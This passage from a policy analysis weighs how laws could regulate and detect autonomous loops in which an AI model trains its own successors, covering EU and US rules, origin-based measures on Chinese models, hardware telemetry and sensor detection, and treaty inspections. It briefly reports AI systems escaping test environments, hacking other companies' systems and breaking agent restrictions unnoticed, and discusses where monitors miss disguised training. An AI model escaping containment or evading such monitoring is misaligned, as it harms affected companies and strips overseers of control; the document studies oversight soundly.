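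The AI Act treats a company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk AI system as that system's provider, and Hacker and Holweg would extend this by analogy to general-purpose models. In version D, a researcher who released the weights under the university's name might then become a provider after a single round, but could avoid this by choosing an invented name. The Commission's test for modifiers has no such rule. Hacker and Holweg also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect the researcher.

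### When the download is already an offence

Under S. 5493, the amount of computing would not matter. If the downloaded model had a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the researcher would possess a forbidden system as soon as the download finished, and all four versions begin with that download. If Reason is right that AI already in use has the listed traits, a strong open-weight model might well qualify. The recklessness standard might still protect a researcher who had no reason to suspect what the model could do.

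If the downloaded model has none of the listed traits, the versions could end differently, but supervision would not be the reason. A researcher who fine-tuned the model by hand until it could automate AI research would have developed a forbidden system, as would a researcher whose loop achieved the same result. The penalties also cover attempts. In version C, the researcher tells the model to raise its score on AI research tasks, and a prosecutor could call that an attempt to develop the first trait even if the loop failed. The prosecutor could make the same argument about version A if the researcher wrote down the same goal.

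The loop would mainly make the case easier to prove. If a model completes hundreds of rounds unaided, it can automate at least part of AI research, and a researcher who set it up to do so would struggle to claim they had overlooked that possibility. In version A, the prosecutor would need a separate test of the model and evidence that the researcher knew the risk.

Version D would add deployment to possession and make the offence much harder to undo. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could do this on one university's cluster, but once the weights were public, they would have to find every copy.

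Judging by its reported contents, Representative Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would distinguish the versions better. Version C is plainly recursive self-improvement by a model. Version A is not, and version B probably isn't either, because its agent only searches for settings and the work then stops. The Act's reported criminal penalties cover knowing deployment, so the researcher would be at greater legal risk in version D than in version C.

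### Where an activity-based rule would draw the line

The invented clause allows version A because the researcher chooses and launches every run. Version C meets the first four conditions: the agent chooses and launches the training, the training produces a new general-purpose model, nobody approves the rounds, and each model the process keeps becomes the next agent. The researcher set all this up on purpose, so the word "knowingly" offers no defence. The result would be the same for a model from California or one the university had trained itself.

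The remaining condition is the floor on computing, which can change the result. With the earlier figure of 10²² operations in any 30 days, the researcher could legally run a hundred rounds, which take 8.6 × 10²¹ operations, but would cross the floor after about 116. Ten H100s can do 10²² operations in a month at 40% utilisation. On the cluster of 32 chips, the same unattended loop would become an offence after nine days.

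If the floor were lowered to 10²¹, the loop would cross it after 12 rounds. The narrow wording permits PostTrainBench evaluations at any scale, so a legislature that chose it could set the floor quite low without restricting most published research. If it extended the clause to starting points, it would need a higher floor or research licences.

Version B is legal under the narrow wording because the researcher has approved the data and the purpose, and the trial models have no part in choosing the next settings. It is illegal under the broad wording, as any automatic search for a good learning rate would be.

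A few changes would turn version B into version C. The agent might start each trial from the best model so far, then choose new data when the gains slowed, and finally hand the work to the model it had just trained. Each step looks small, and a researcher who had approved "tuning" might not notice the difference. Batch approval with the limits suggested earlier would help, because the researcher in version B has fixed the data and the purpose but has set no maximum number of runs. If the agent went beyond its instructions without the researcher's knowledge, the researcher would not have knowingly run a loop, although a regulator might reasonably ask why nothing had stopped it.

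Publishing the model is not a further offence under the invented clause, so the researcher in version D has committed the same offence as in version C. Somebody who downloads the published weights and fine-tunes them by hand commits no offence. Yet publication may be the most dangerous step, because it lets everyone else benefit from the loop and nobody can reverse it. A legislature could create a separate offence of knowingly publishing a model that came from an unlicensed loop. It would have to decide which later versions the offence covered, since people may go on modifying and republishing such a model for years.

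An origin-based rule would ignore all these differences. Under the specimen rule given earlier, the researcher would have to register the model in all four versions if China were on the list. With a domestic model, the researcher could run the closed loop without registering anything.

The table gives the results for the example's model, except where it specifies a larger one.

| Rule | A: by hand | B: agent tunes one approved run | C: closed loop | D: closed loop, then publication |
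|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| The same laws, original model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably no duties | Probably no duties | Probably no duties | Probably no duties; a transparency report if the researcher counts as a frontier developer |
| EU AI Act | No duties | No duties | No duties | Probably no duties below a third of the original compute |
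| S. 5493, precursor ban | Illegal if the model has a listed trait | Illegal if the model has a listed trait | Illegal if the model has a listed trait; possibly an attempt if not | As in C, with deployment as a further breach |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Legal | Probably legal | Banned without approval | Banned without approval; criminal penalties for knowing deployment |
| Invented clause, narrow wording | Legal | Legal | Illegal above the computing floor | As in C |
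| Invented clause, broad wording | Legal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Origin-based specimen, with China listed | Must register | Must register | Must register | Must register |

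## Can the law reach the foreign developer or the download instead?

A legislature could keep a developer-based law and deal with foreign models separately. It could extend the law to the foreign company that trained the model, restrict the model itself, or rely on the company's own government to control exports. Each option affects which models people can lawfully obtain, but none distinguishes a researcher who fine-tunes a model by hand from one who leaves it to train its own successors.

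### Binding the foreign company

The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before the model reaches the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the Commission's requests for information. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission. But the Commission cannot fine the representative, because the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply only to providers.

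The open-source exemption frees developers of models without systemic risk from appointing a representative, as well as from providing the technical documentation. The Chinese company in the running example would therefore owe only the copyright policy and the summary of its training data. The Commission's guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences require separate commercial agreements for certain uses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that some Chinese developers' new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate their own terms. A company with such a licence would have to appoint a representative.

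A company with no offices or bank accounts in the EU can largely ignore a fine. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but courts generally do not collect penalties for foreign governments. European privacy regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no establishment in the EU. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after fines from several other countries had failed to change its conduct, and then began investigating whether its directors could be personally liable.

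The stronger sanction is losing access to the European market. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that sells subscriptions in Europe has a reason to comply. This sanction works less well when the model's weights are already public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, and a regulator would have to act against the host to remove them. A company can also formally leave the market by excluding the EU from a model's licence while the weights stay online, as Tencent did with several of its Hunyuan models.

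The American state laws have a similar reach in principle. New York and Illinois cover large developers that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in the state, wherever the company is based. California's definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, although courts usually presume that a state's statutes apply only to conduct within it. A court would also need a sufficient link between the company and the state, and uploading a file for anyone to download is a weaker link than selling subscriptions to Californians. These laws would not cover the model in the example in any case, because it used only 3% of the compute needed to meet their threshold.

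At most, duties on a foreign company could lead it not to publish a model if its risk assessment showed that people could easily set the model to train its own successors.

### American measures against Chinese models

The US government has so far restricted its own use of Chinese models more than anyone else's. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described the approach in mid-October as a mixture of technical defences, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors. The main measure in force is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order, issued in July and published in October, that requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products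 built on DeepSeek, but it exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that it does not apply to private computers.

Officials have also considered the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that listing a Chinese laboratory would effectively block American access to its technology. That seems overstated for open weights, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, yet it has published what the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according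 to the House Homeland Security Committee.

A milder plan would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, November 2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it would become a formal rule.

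The House committees want to go further, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They compare the situation to Huawei's, whose cheap network equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to replace.

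Other proposals would target suppliers. Lawfare reports that the Treasury secretary has said sanctions are "on the table" and that there is pressure to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

The broadest bill is an older one, S. 321, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous. It would amend the federal criminal code. According to *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from the senator's office, the bill would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, doing research with Chinese companies, and investing in Chinese AI. Gupta and Reddie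 (2025) objected in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could weaken the American lead it was meant to protect. It had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, and like S. 5493 it will lapse with the current Congress.

### What a rule about origin would catch

Hawley's import ban could make version A, fine-tuning by hand, illegal. The offence would be importing the model, so it would be no defence that the researcher chose every run personally or trained the model for a harmless task, such as sorting old letters by date. A lawyer might still question whether the researcher imported anything if they downloaded the file from a server in Virginia to which someone else had copied it. The ban on joint research would not apply, because the researcher has no contact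 with the Chinese company.

Neither the import ban nor any of the federal measures would cover a researcher who ran version C's closed loop on an American open-weight model, however powerful the result. The loop might be more dangerous if the American model were better at AI research. Hawley's bill might apply, but only if the researcher published the weights, as in version D, because people in China could then download them and a prosecutor might call that an export.

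| Measure | Status | Hand-tuning a Chinese model | Closed loop on an American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force | Allowed outside federal agencies | Not covered |
| Disclosure plan | Under discussion | Allowed; the user might have to disclose it | Not covered |
| House committees' contract ban | Recommended | Forbidden on federal contract work | Not covered |
| Hawley's S. 321 | Introduced, not passed | Illegal if the download is an import | Not covered unless it involves China |

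Models of mixed origin are harder to classify. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own R1 model. Most of their training was American, but they learned their style of reasoning from a Chinese model. A statute would have to specify which contribution determines a model's origin, and a court would need evidence of that contribution. The House Homeland Security Committee observes that people can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products, without disclosing where it came from.

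Supporters of these measures are mainly concerned about hidden behaviour in Chinese models, cyberattacks and commercial dependence on a rival, and they could fairly reply that they were not trying to stop autonomous training. A model's origin is a reasonable criterion for those three concerns, but it is a poor substitute for a rule on successor training, because the danger of an autonomous training loop depends on what the model can do and how people run it.

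### Reviewing open-weight models from any country

In 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the review should include them and that Congress should make it compulsory. Any model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass before it could enter the American market, and the government would ban models that failed.

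The case for equal treatment rests partly on accidents during testing. MacCarthy reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, as closed American models have done, but did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 did alter another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would make little sense to examine Kimi K3 more strictly than Muse Spark 1.1.

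Critics answer that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. Fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too, as MacCarthy points out, but only a closed model's developer can cancel a customer's account when it notices. A review of open weights would therefore have to test the model with its safeguards removed.

This proposal would cover American models, which origin-based rules leave out. But it would restrict models based on their capabilities. If the review found that a model could run a successor-training loop and the government banned the model, the researcher could not lawfully use it even for version A. If the model passed, the researcher could run version C without breaking any rule. Reviewers would also assess the model as released, although a loop is meant to turn it into a different model.

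### Relying on China's export controls

China could stop some models from reaching the researcher. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 additions to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one, with 23 of the 40 related to AI. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or important government work.

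According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through programming interfaces. The ministries set 15 November as the deadline for comments, after which they will settle a final list. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes consultant Leonhard Xu as saying that companies must register the listed exports immediately and that a control is usually not a ban.

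The draft would not affect the weights in the running example, which are already public, but it could affect their successors. A Chinese company might have to apply for a licence before publishing its next model, and officials could refuse if they decided the release did not serve China's interests. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which gives officials a reason to approve most releases. It also reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. American and European legislatures have no say in which policy China adopts, so they cannot treat Chinese controls as a substitute for their own laws. MacCarthy proposes negotiating, and argues that the US would have more leverage if access to its market depended on passing the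 safety review.

### If nobody can recall the weights, what can a ban do?

Published weights cannot be recalled, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. The developer of a closed model, however, can shut off access to it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Moonshot could not do the same to copies of Kimi K2 on other people's computers.

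The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, concludes that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still get them. A ban can also reach websites that host the weights and cloud companies that rent out computers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, similarly argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

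The hosts matter more for large models than for small ones. At one byte each, Kimi K2's trillion parameters fill a terabyte, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least 13 chips. Most people would have to rent them, and a cloud company could refuse to run a banned model. A model with a few billion parameters fits on a home computer, where no host or cloud company is involved after the download.

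The objection also assumes that the danger comes from criminals, which is largely right for cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee describes an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule about downloads will not deter someone like that. But an autonomous loop could also go wrong when a well-meaning researcher runs it. Universities and companies would mostly obey a ban, because they have lawyers, insurers and reputations. They also own much of the hardware that could run a serious loop, so a law that stopped only them would still prevent many of the possible accidents.

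The same reasoning, however, weakens the case for banning the download. A university that would obey a ban on the model would probably also obey a ban on the autonomous training loop, which would still let it fine-tune by hand. The advantage of a download ban is that a host can check a file against a list, whereas it can't see what a researcher does with the file afterwards.

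## How would a breach be noticed?

An agency enforcing a developer-based law already knows whom to watch. Only a handful of companies have the heaviest duties under the American state laws, and each must publish a safety framework and send regular summaries to a government office. If one of them files nothing, the missing document is evidence of a breach. An agency enforcing a rule against the autonomous loop wouldn't know in advance whom to watch, and it would have to find an act that may take only a few chips and a few days. In version C, where the researcher leaves a closed loop running on a downloaded model, a hundred rounds would take about eight days on 32 H100 chips.

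### Watching a few large companies

Filings can show that a company has done its paperwork, but they may not show whether it runs an autonomous training loop. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in their IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

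An outside auditor could learn more by asking for the records of individual training runs and checking whether a person approved each run. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has gone further and told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That is a serious problem for an auditor who has to judge how dangerous a model is, but it matters less for checking who approved a training run, which is closer to bookkeeping.

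Several bills in Congress would add to what companies must report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. It would also require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford count a revised version of the act among three serious bills now under consideration, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. All these bills target advanced models and the companies that develop them, so an agency would probably learn little about a university from them.

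Employees can reveal what the filings leave out. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report work they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. But employees can miss problems too. OpenAI's staff did not notice for nearly two weeks that its agents had broken their restrictions.

### What the researcher and colleagues disclose

Outside the large companies, the best evidence usually comes from the researcher. A paper, published code or a model card (the document that describes a released model) may describe the whole loop, including which system proposed the changes, how many rounds it ran and where people intervened. The papers on PostTrainBench and ReSI, for example, describe their procedures in enough detail for a lawyer to apply the invented clause to them. An agency could search for such papers with little effort. In version D, the agency would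 also have the published weights.

Version C leaves no public trace unless the researcher writes about it. A ban would give researchers a reason not to, and they would publish fewer papers about it as an agency brought more cases based on them.

Colleagues are the next best source, because students, co-authors and cluster staff often know what a project is for. Scheduling software on university clusters usually records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Those records would not show whether the researcher or the model chose each run, but an administrator who noticed eight days of heavy use could ask the researcher.

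University compliance offices already review experiments on people and exports of controlled technology. They could add a question about autonomous training to their forms, and most researchers would probably answer it honestly. But these offices rarely inspect computers, so they would mainly learn what researchers chose to tell them.

SB 53 would not protect a research assistant who reported version C, because the university is not a frontier developer. But California's general labour law protects employees who report a violation of any state or federal statute, so it would cover the assistant's report if a legislature made the loop illegal.

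### Records at AI and cloud companies

If a commercial model runs the loop, the company hosting the model receives every instruction, the code the agent writes and the results it reads. Those records could make an autonomous loop easy to identify, since they would contain hundreds of decisions about training and hardly any messages from a person. AI companies already search their customers' conversations for some kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), notes that it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is.

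Version C produces no such records. The downloaded model is the agent, it runs on the university's own chips, and any logs stay there.

A cloud company that rents out chips knows the customer's name, the payment details, the number of chips and the hours. At the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing for a hundred rounds would cost about $18,000, which is not unusual for a research group. The bill does not show what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that cloud providers have many customers, whose workloads probably differ. Each provider sees only its own customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that detection is hard when providers do not share information.

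Until January 2025, the US government required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A hundred rounds of version C would use less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold.

### Can a sensor recognise training?

Training a model puts a different load on a chip from running one, because training also works backwards through the model and updates the weights. Three studies from 2026 tested whether an outsider could use such differences to recognise training without seeing any code or data.

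Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the latest data-centre models. They fitted a random forest, a statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to distinguish training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time. It caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised training when the disguise was among the most difficult and the classifier had not been fitted to examples of it. The method also relies on the chip's owner not falsifying the measurements, so it would need tamper-resistant hardware.

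An external sensor avoids some of that dependence on the owner. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise. The classifier caught at least 99% of each of three kinds of disguised training. It caught between 48% and 88% of a fourth kind, and an additional test raised that to at least 98%. But they tested only one type of chip, and an inspector would need physical access to fit the sensor.

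In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor to recognise permitted work instead. The operator declares what the chip will do, the monitor learns what that work looks like, and anything else raises an alarm. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

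The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a thousand chips would produce more than a hundred false alarms an hour. The method also needs accurate sample recordings of the permitted work. If they are faulty, the monitor can miss training with no sign that anything is wrong.

These are impressive results for detecting whether a particular chip is training a model. They cover fine-tuning, so a sensor on the university's chips would probably detect version C. It would also detect version A, because fine-tuning by hand updates the weights in the same way. The legal difference is who decided on the next run, and power and temperature readings do not show that. Runs that follow one another all night might be a hint, although ordinary scheduling software produces the same pattern.

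Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 2,000 are training and one is an illegal loop. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other jobs. At those rates, it would flag about 2,200 jobs, and someone would still have to work out which one broke the law.

Sensors might be more useful if the law also required a record of human approvals. An inspector could then compare the number of training runs with the number of approvals, and a hundred runs with one approval would need explaining. None of the three studies tested this.

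Measurements of a whole data centre are even less suited to detecting breaches of version C. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility with one dominant workload and treats smaller training and fine-tuning runs as background. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recognising frontier-scale training by the number of chips, their steady use near peak speed and the way they communicate. A loop of short runs on 32 chips, which spends most of its computing generating text, would have few of these features.

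### Registers of chips

A chip register shows who owns the hardware and where it is, which gives inspectors a list of places to visit, but it does not show how the chips are used. An inspector who visited the university could learn from the agent's logs whether a person had approved each round, but would first need a reason to choose that university and that week.

| Signal | Who holds it | Does it separate a loop from ordinary training? | Available in version C? |
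|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, code or model card | The public | Yes, if the account is complete | Only if the researcher publishes one |
| Colleagues and compliance office | The university | Often | Yes, if somebody asks or reports |
| Records of a hosted agent | The AI company | Yes | No, the model runs locally |
| Cloud customer and usage data | The cloud company | No | No, the university owns the cluster |
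| Workload classification | Whoever operates the sensor | No | Only with sensors on the cluster |
| Chip register | The government | No | Only if a register covers the cluster |

### The draft treaty's inspectors

MIRI's draft treaty combines most of these signals. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and list the location, type and number of their chips. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

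Monitoring inside the declared facilities would be continuous. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. Training runs of up to 10²² operations would need no approval, but anyone planning a larger one would have to submit the code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

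The university's 32 chips are over the limit of 16, so the cluster would be monitored. But a hundred rounds of version C, including the agent's own computing, add up to 8.6 × 10²¹ operations, which is just below the level that requires approval. A single round is far below it. On 16 chips, the same hundred rounds would take about 16 days, and the cluster would not have to be in a declared facility.

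Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, which might cover version C even where the limits on computing do not. Officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. That seems feasible for a small profession. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If an agent can do the research, some of those people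 could run a loop without ever having been in the group officials were watching.

They add that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous research. An autonomous loop involves both, and inspectors would be more likely to notice the training than the planning.

### Reporting by companies and the monitoring bill

Fist and colleagues recommend less intrusive measures, most of which would help the government understand the leading companies. They want those companies to publish how often people review or intervene in each type of research task, and how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. These figures would measure autonomy fairly directly, but the companies would publish them voluntarily, because Fist and colleagues would limit legal mandates to matters such as risk management, incidents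 and protection for whistleblowers.

Their other recommendations deal with verification, which they think barely 50 people worldwide work on. The federal testing body, CAISI, would lead a consortium with the industry to develop the technology. It would provide hardware for experiments, offer prizes and build a data centre whose uses outsiders could check. Two federal research agencies would fund further work, and the Commerce Department would keep a register of chips based on what manufacturers know about their customers.

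That register might list the university as the owner of 32 chips, but would not show how it used them. Fist and colleagues also doubt that anyone could verify compliance with a rule that allowed some training only if it aimed to make a model safer. If they are right, a legislature that exempted safety research from a ban on the loop would have to rely heavily on what researchers said about their purpose.

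The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) would give the government access to some of the companies' figures. Its sponsors announced it in late August 2026, according to MeriTalk. The bill was still at the introduction stage in September, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, and it will lapse with the current Congress. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides justifies the bill partly by citing an incident in which an AI system broke out of a test and compromised another company's systems without any federal agency knowing in advance.

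Developers would also have to explain how they estimated the amount of work completed without human review. The reported requirements set no minimum amount of computing, so a participating company's estimate could include even a small loop. But the bill works through federal testing agreements, which a university using a downloaded model does not have. The bill could still help indirectly, because CAISI can download an open-weight model and test how well it does AI research. An agency would then know which models were a concern, but not who was using them.

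| Scheme | Smallest activity that officials could notice | What they would learn about version C |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Use of any cluster larger than 16 H100s | The cluster is training; a hundred rounds need no approval |
| IFP's recommendations | Automated research that leading companies report; sales of chips | The university owns the chips |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Unreviewed work at companies with federal testing agreements | Nothing |

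### Is a rule worth having if few breaches come to light?

At present, an agency would probably hear of version C only if the researcher or a colleague mentioned it. Supporters of a ban can reply that many laws work without constant detection. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so a ban that began with publication and funding would have a large effect. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may already make domestic enforcement feasible without new technology. They compare checking a sample of a data centre's work to a tax audit, which deters people because the auditor might pick any receipt.

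In the simplest model of deterrence, a person obeys the rule when

p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught, L is what the person would then lose, and G is what the person gains by breaking the rule. If the loop is worth $20,000 to the researcher and the chance of being caught is 1%, the loss has to exceed $2 million. A university could lose that much in research grants, which is one reason to expect universities to obey. For an individual, a legislature might be tempted to make up for the low chance with a very long prison sentence. But criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity does.

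The tax comparison is less encouraging for Version C. The US Internal Revenue Service has estimated that people misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report to it and withhold tax from, but 55% of income that hardly anyone else reports. A loop that uses a hosted agent or rented chips is like wages because another company has a record of it, while Version C is more like the income that hardly anyone else reports.

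The main argument against such a rule is that an agency that depends on papers and honest answers to forms would mostly catch rule-breakers who are open about their work. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories or creating regulatory powers that officials are likely to misuse. A rarely enforced ban could do both, since officials would have wide discretion over whom to investigate.

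Researchers who use Chinese models might reasonably fear something like the Justice Department's China Initiative. From 2018, the department prosecuted university researchers under the initiative, often for failing to disclose links with China, and several of the cases collapsed. It ended the programme in 2022 because of a widespread perception of bias, although its own review found no evidence that bias had driven the prosecutions.

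One response is to ban only what inspectors can detect. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A legislature could likewise apply its rule only above the amount of computing at which inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a loop. But a treaty needs better detection than a domestic law does, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating may abandon the treaty. A university is less likely to start breaking the law because it suspects another laboratory of doing so.

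A ban therefore seems worth having for its effect on institutions, provided that honest researchers can do the work lawfully and report it. A quick, cheap licence would give them a reason to keep publishing. Requiring anyone who runs automated training to record each human approval would also make the rule easier to enforce. An inspector would not have to prove that nobody had approved a round, because the missing record would itself be a breach, much as a missing filing is for a large company.

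## How would a breach be traced to a person and a model?

An agency that suspects an illegal training loop has to prove who was responsible and, under some kinds of rule, which model was involved. Statistical tests can often identify the model, even after someone has fine-tuned and renamed it. They are much less useful for identifying the person, which depends mainly on the laboratory's internal records.

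### Comparing the weights

Provenance testing compares models statistically to tell whether one was derived from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose null hypothesis, the assumption the test is meant to disprove, is that two models began training from separate random weights.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, which are small calculations that the layer combines. Their order is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one model has no particular connection to unit 7 in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the order, which is why unit 7 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 7 in the original.

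The tester measures how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other, then finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The test statistic is the correlation between this pairing and the original numbering. It is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit that has the same number and close to 0 if the pairing is random. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models were independent. With only five units, a random pairing has a 1 in 120 chance of matching every number, so a perfect match would have a p-value of about 0.008. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, the combined p-value for two related models can be too small for ordinary software to represent.

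Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the fine-tuned models, Llemma, had trained on an additional 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of the original model's training data. A hundred rounds of version C, the closed loop, would add only 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the Chinese model's training data, so they would do little to hide where the model came from.

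Other methods are less reliable after heavy fine-tuning. *Transformers Are Born Biased* examined versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens and found that earlier fingerprinting methods can fail when the new training data differ greatly from the old. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also reports that two fingerprints based on weights matched clearly less well after fine-tuning, while its own stayed close to a perfect match for every fine-tuned model tested. A court would therefore need to know which method an expert had used.

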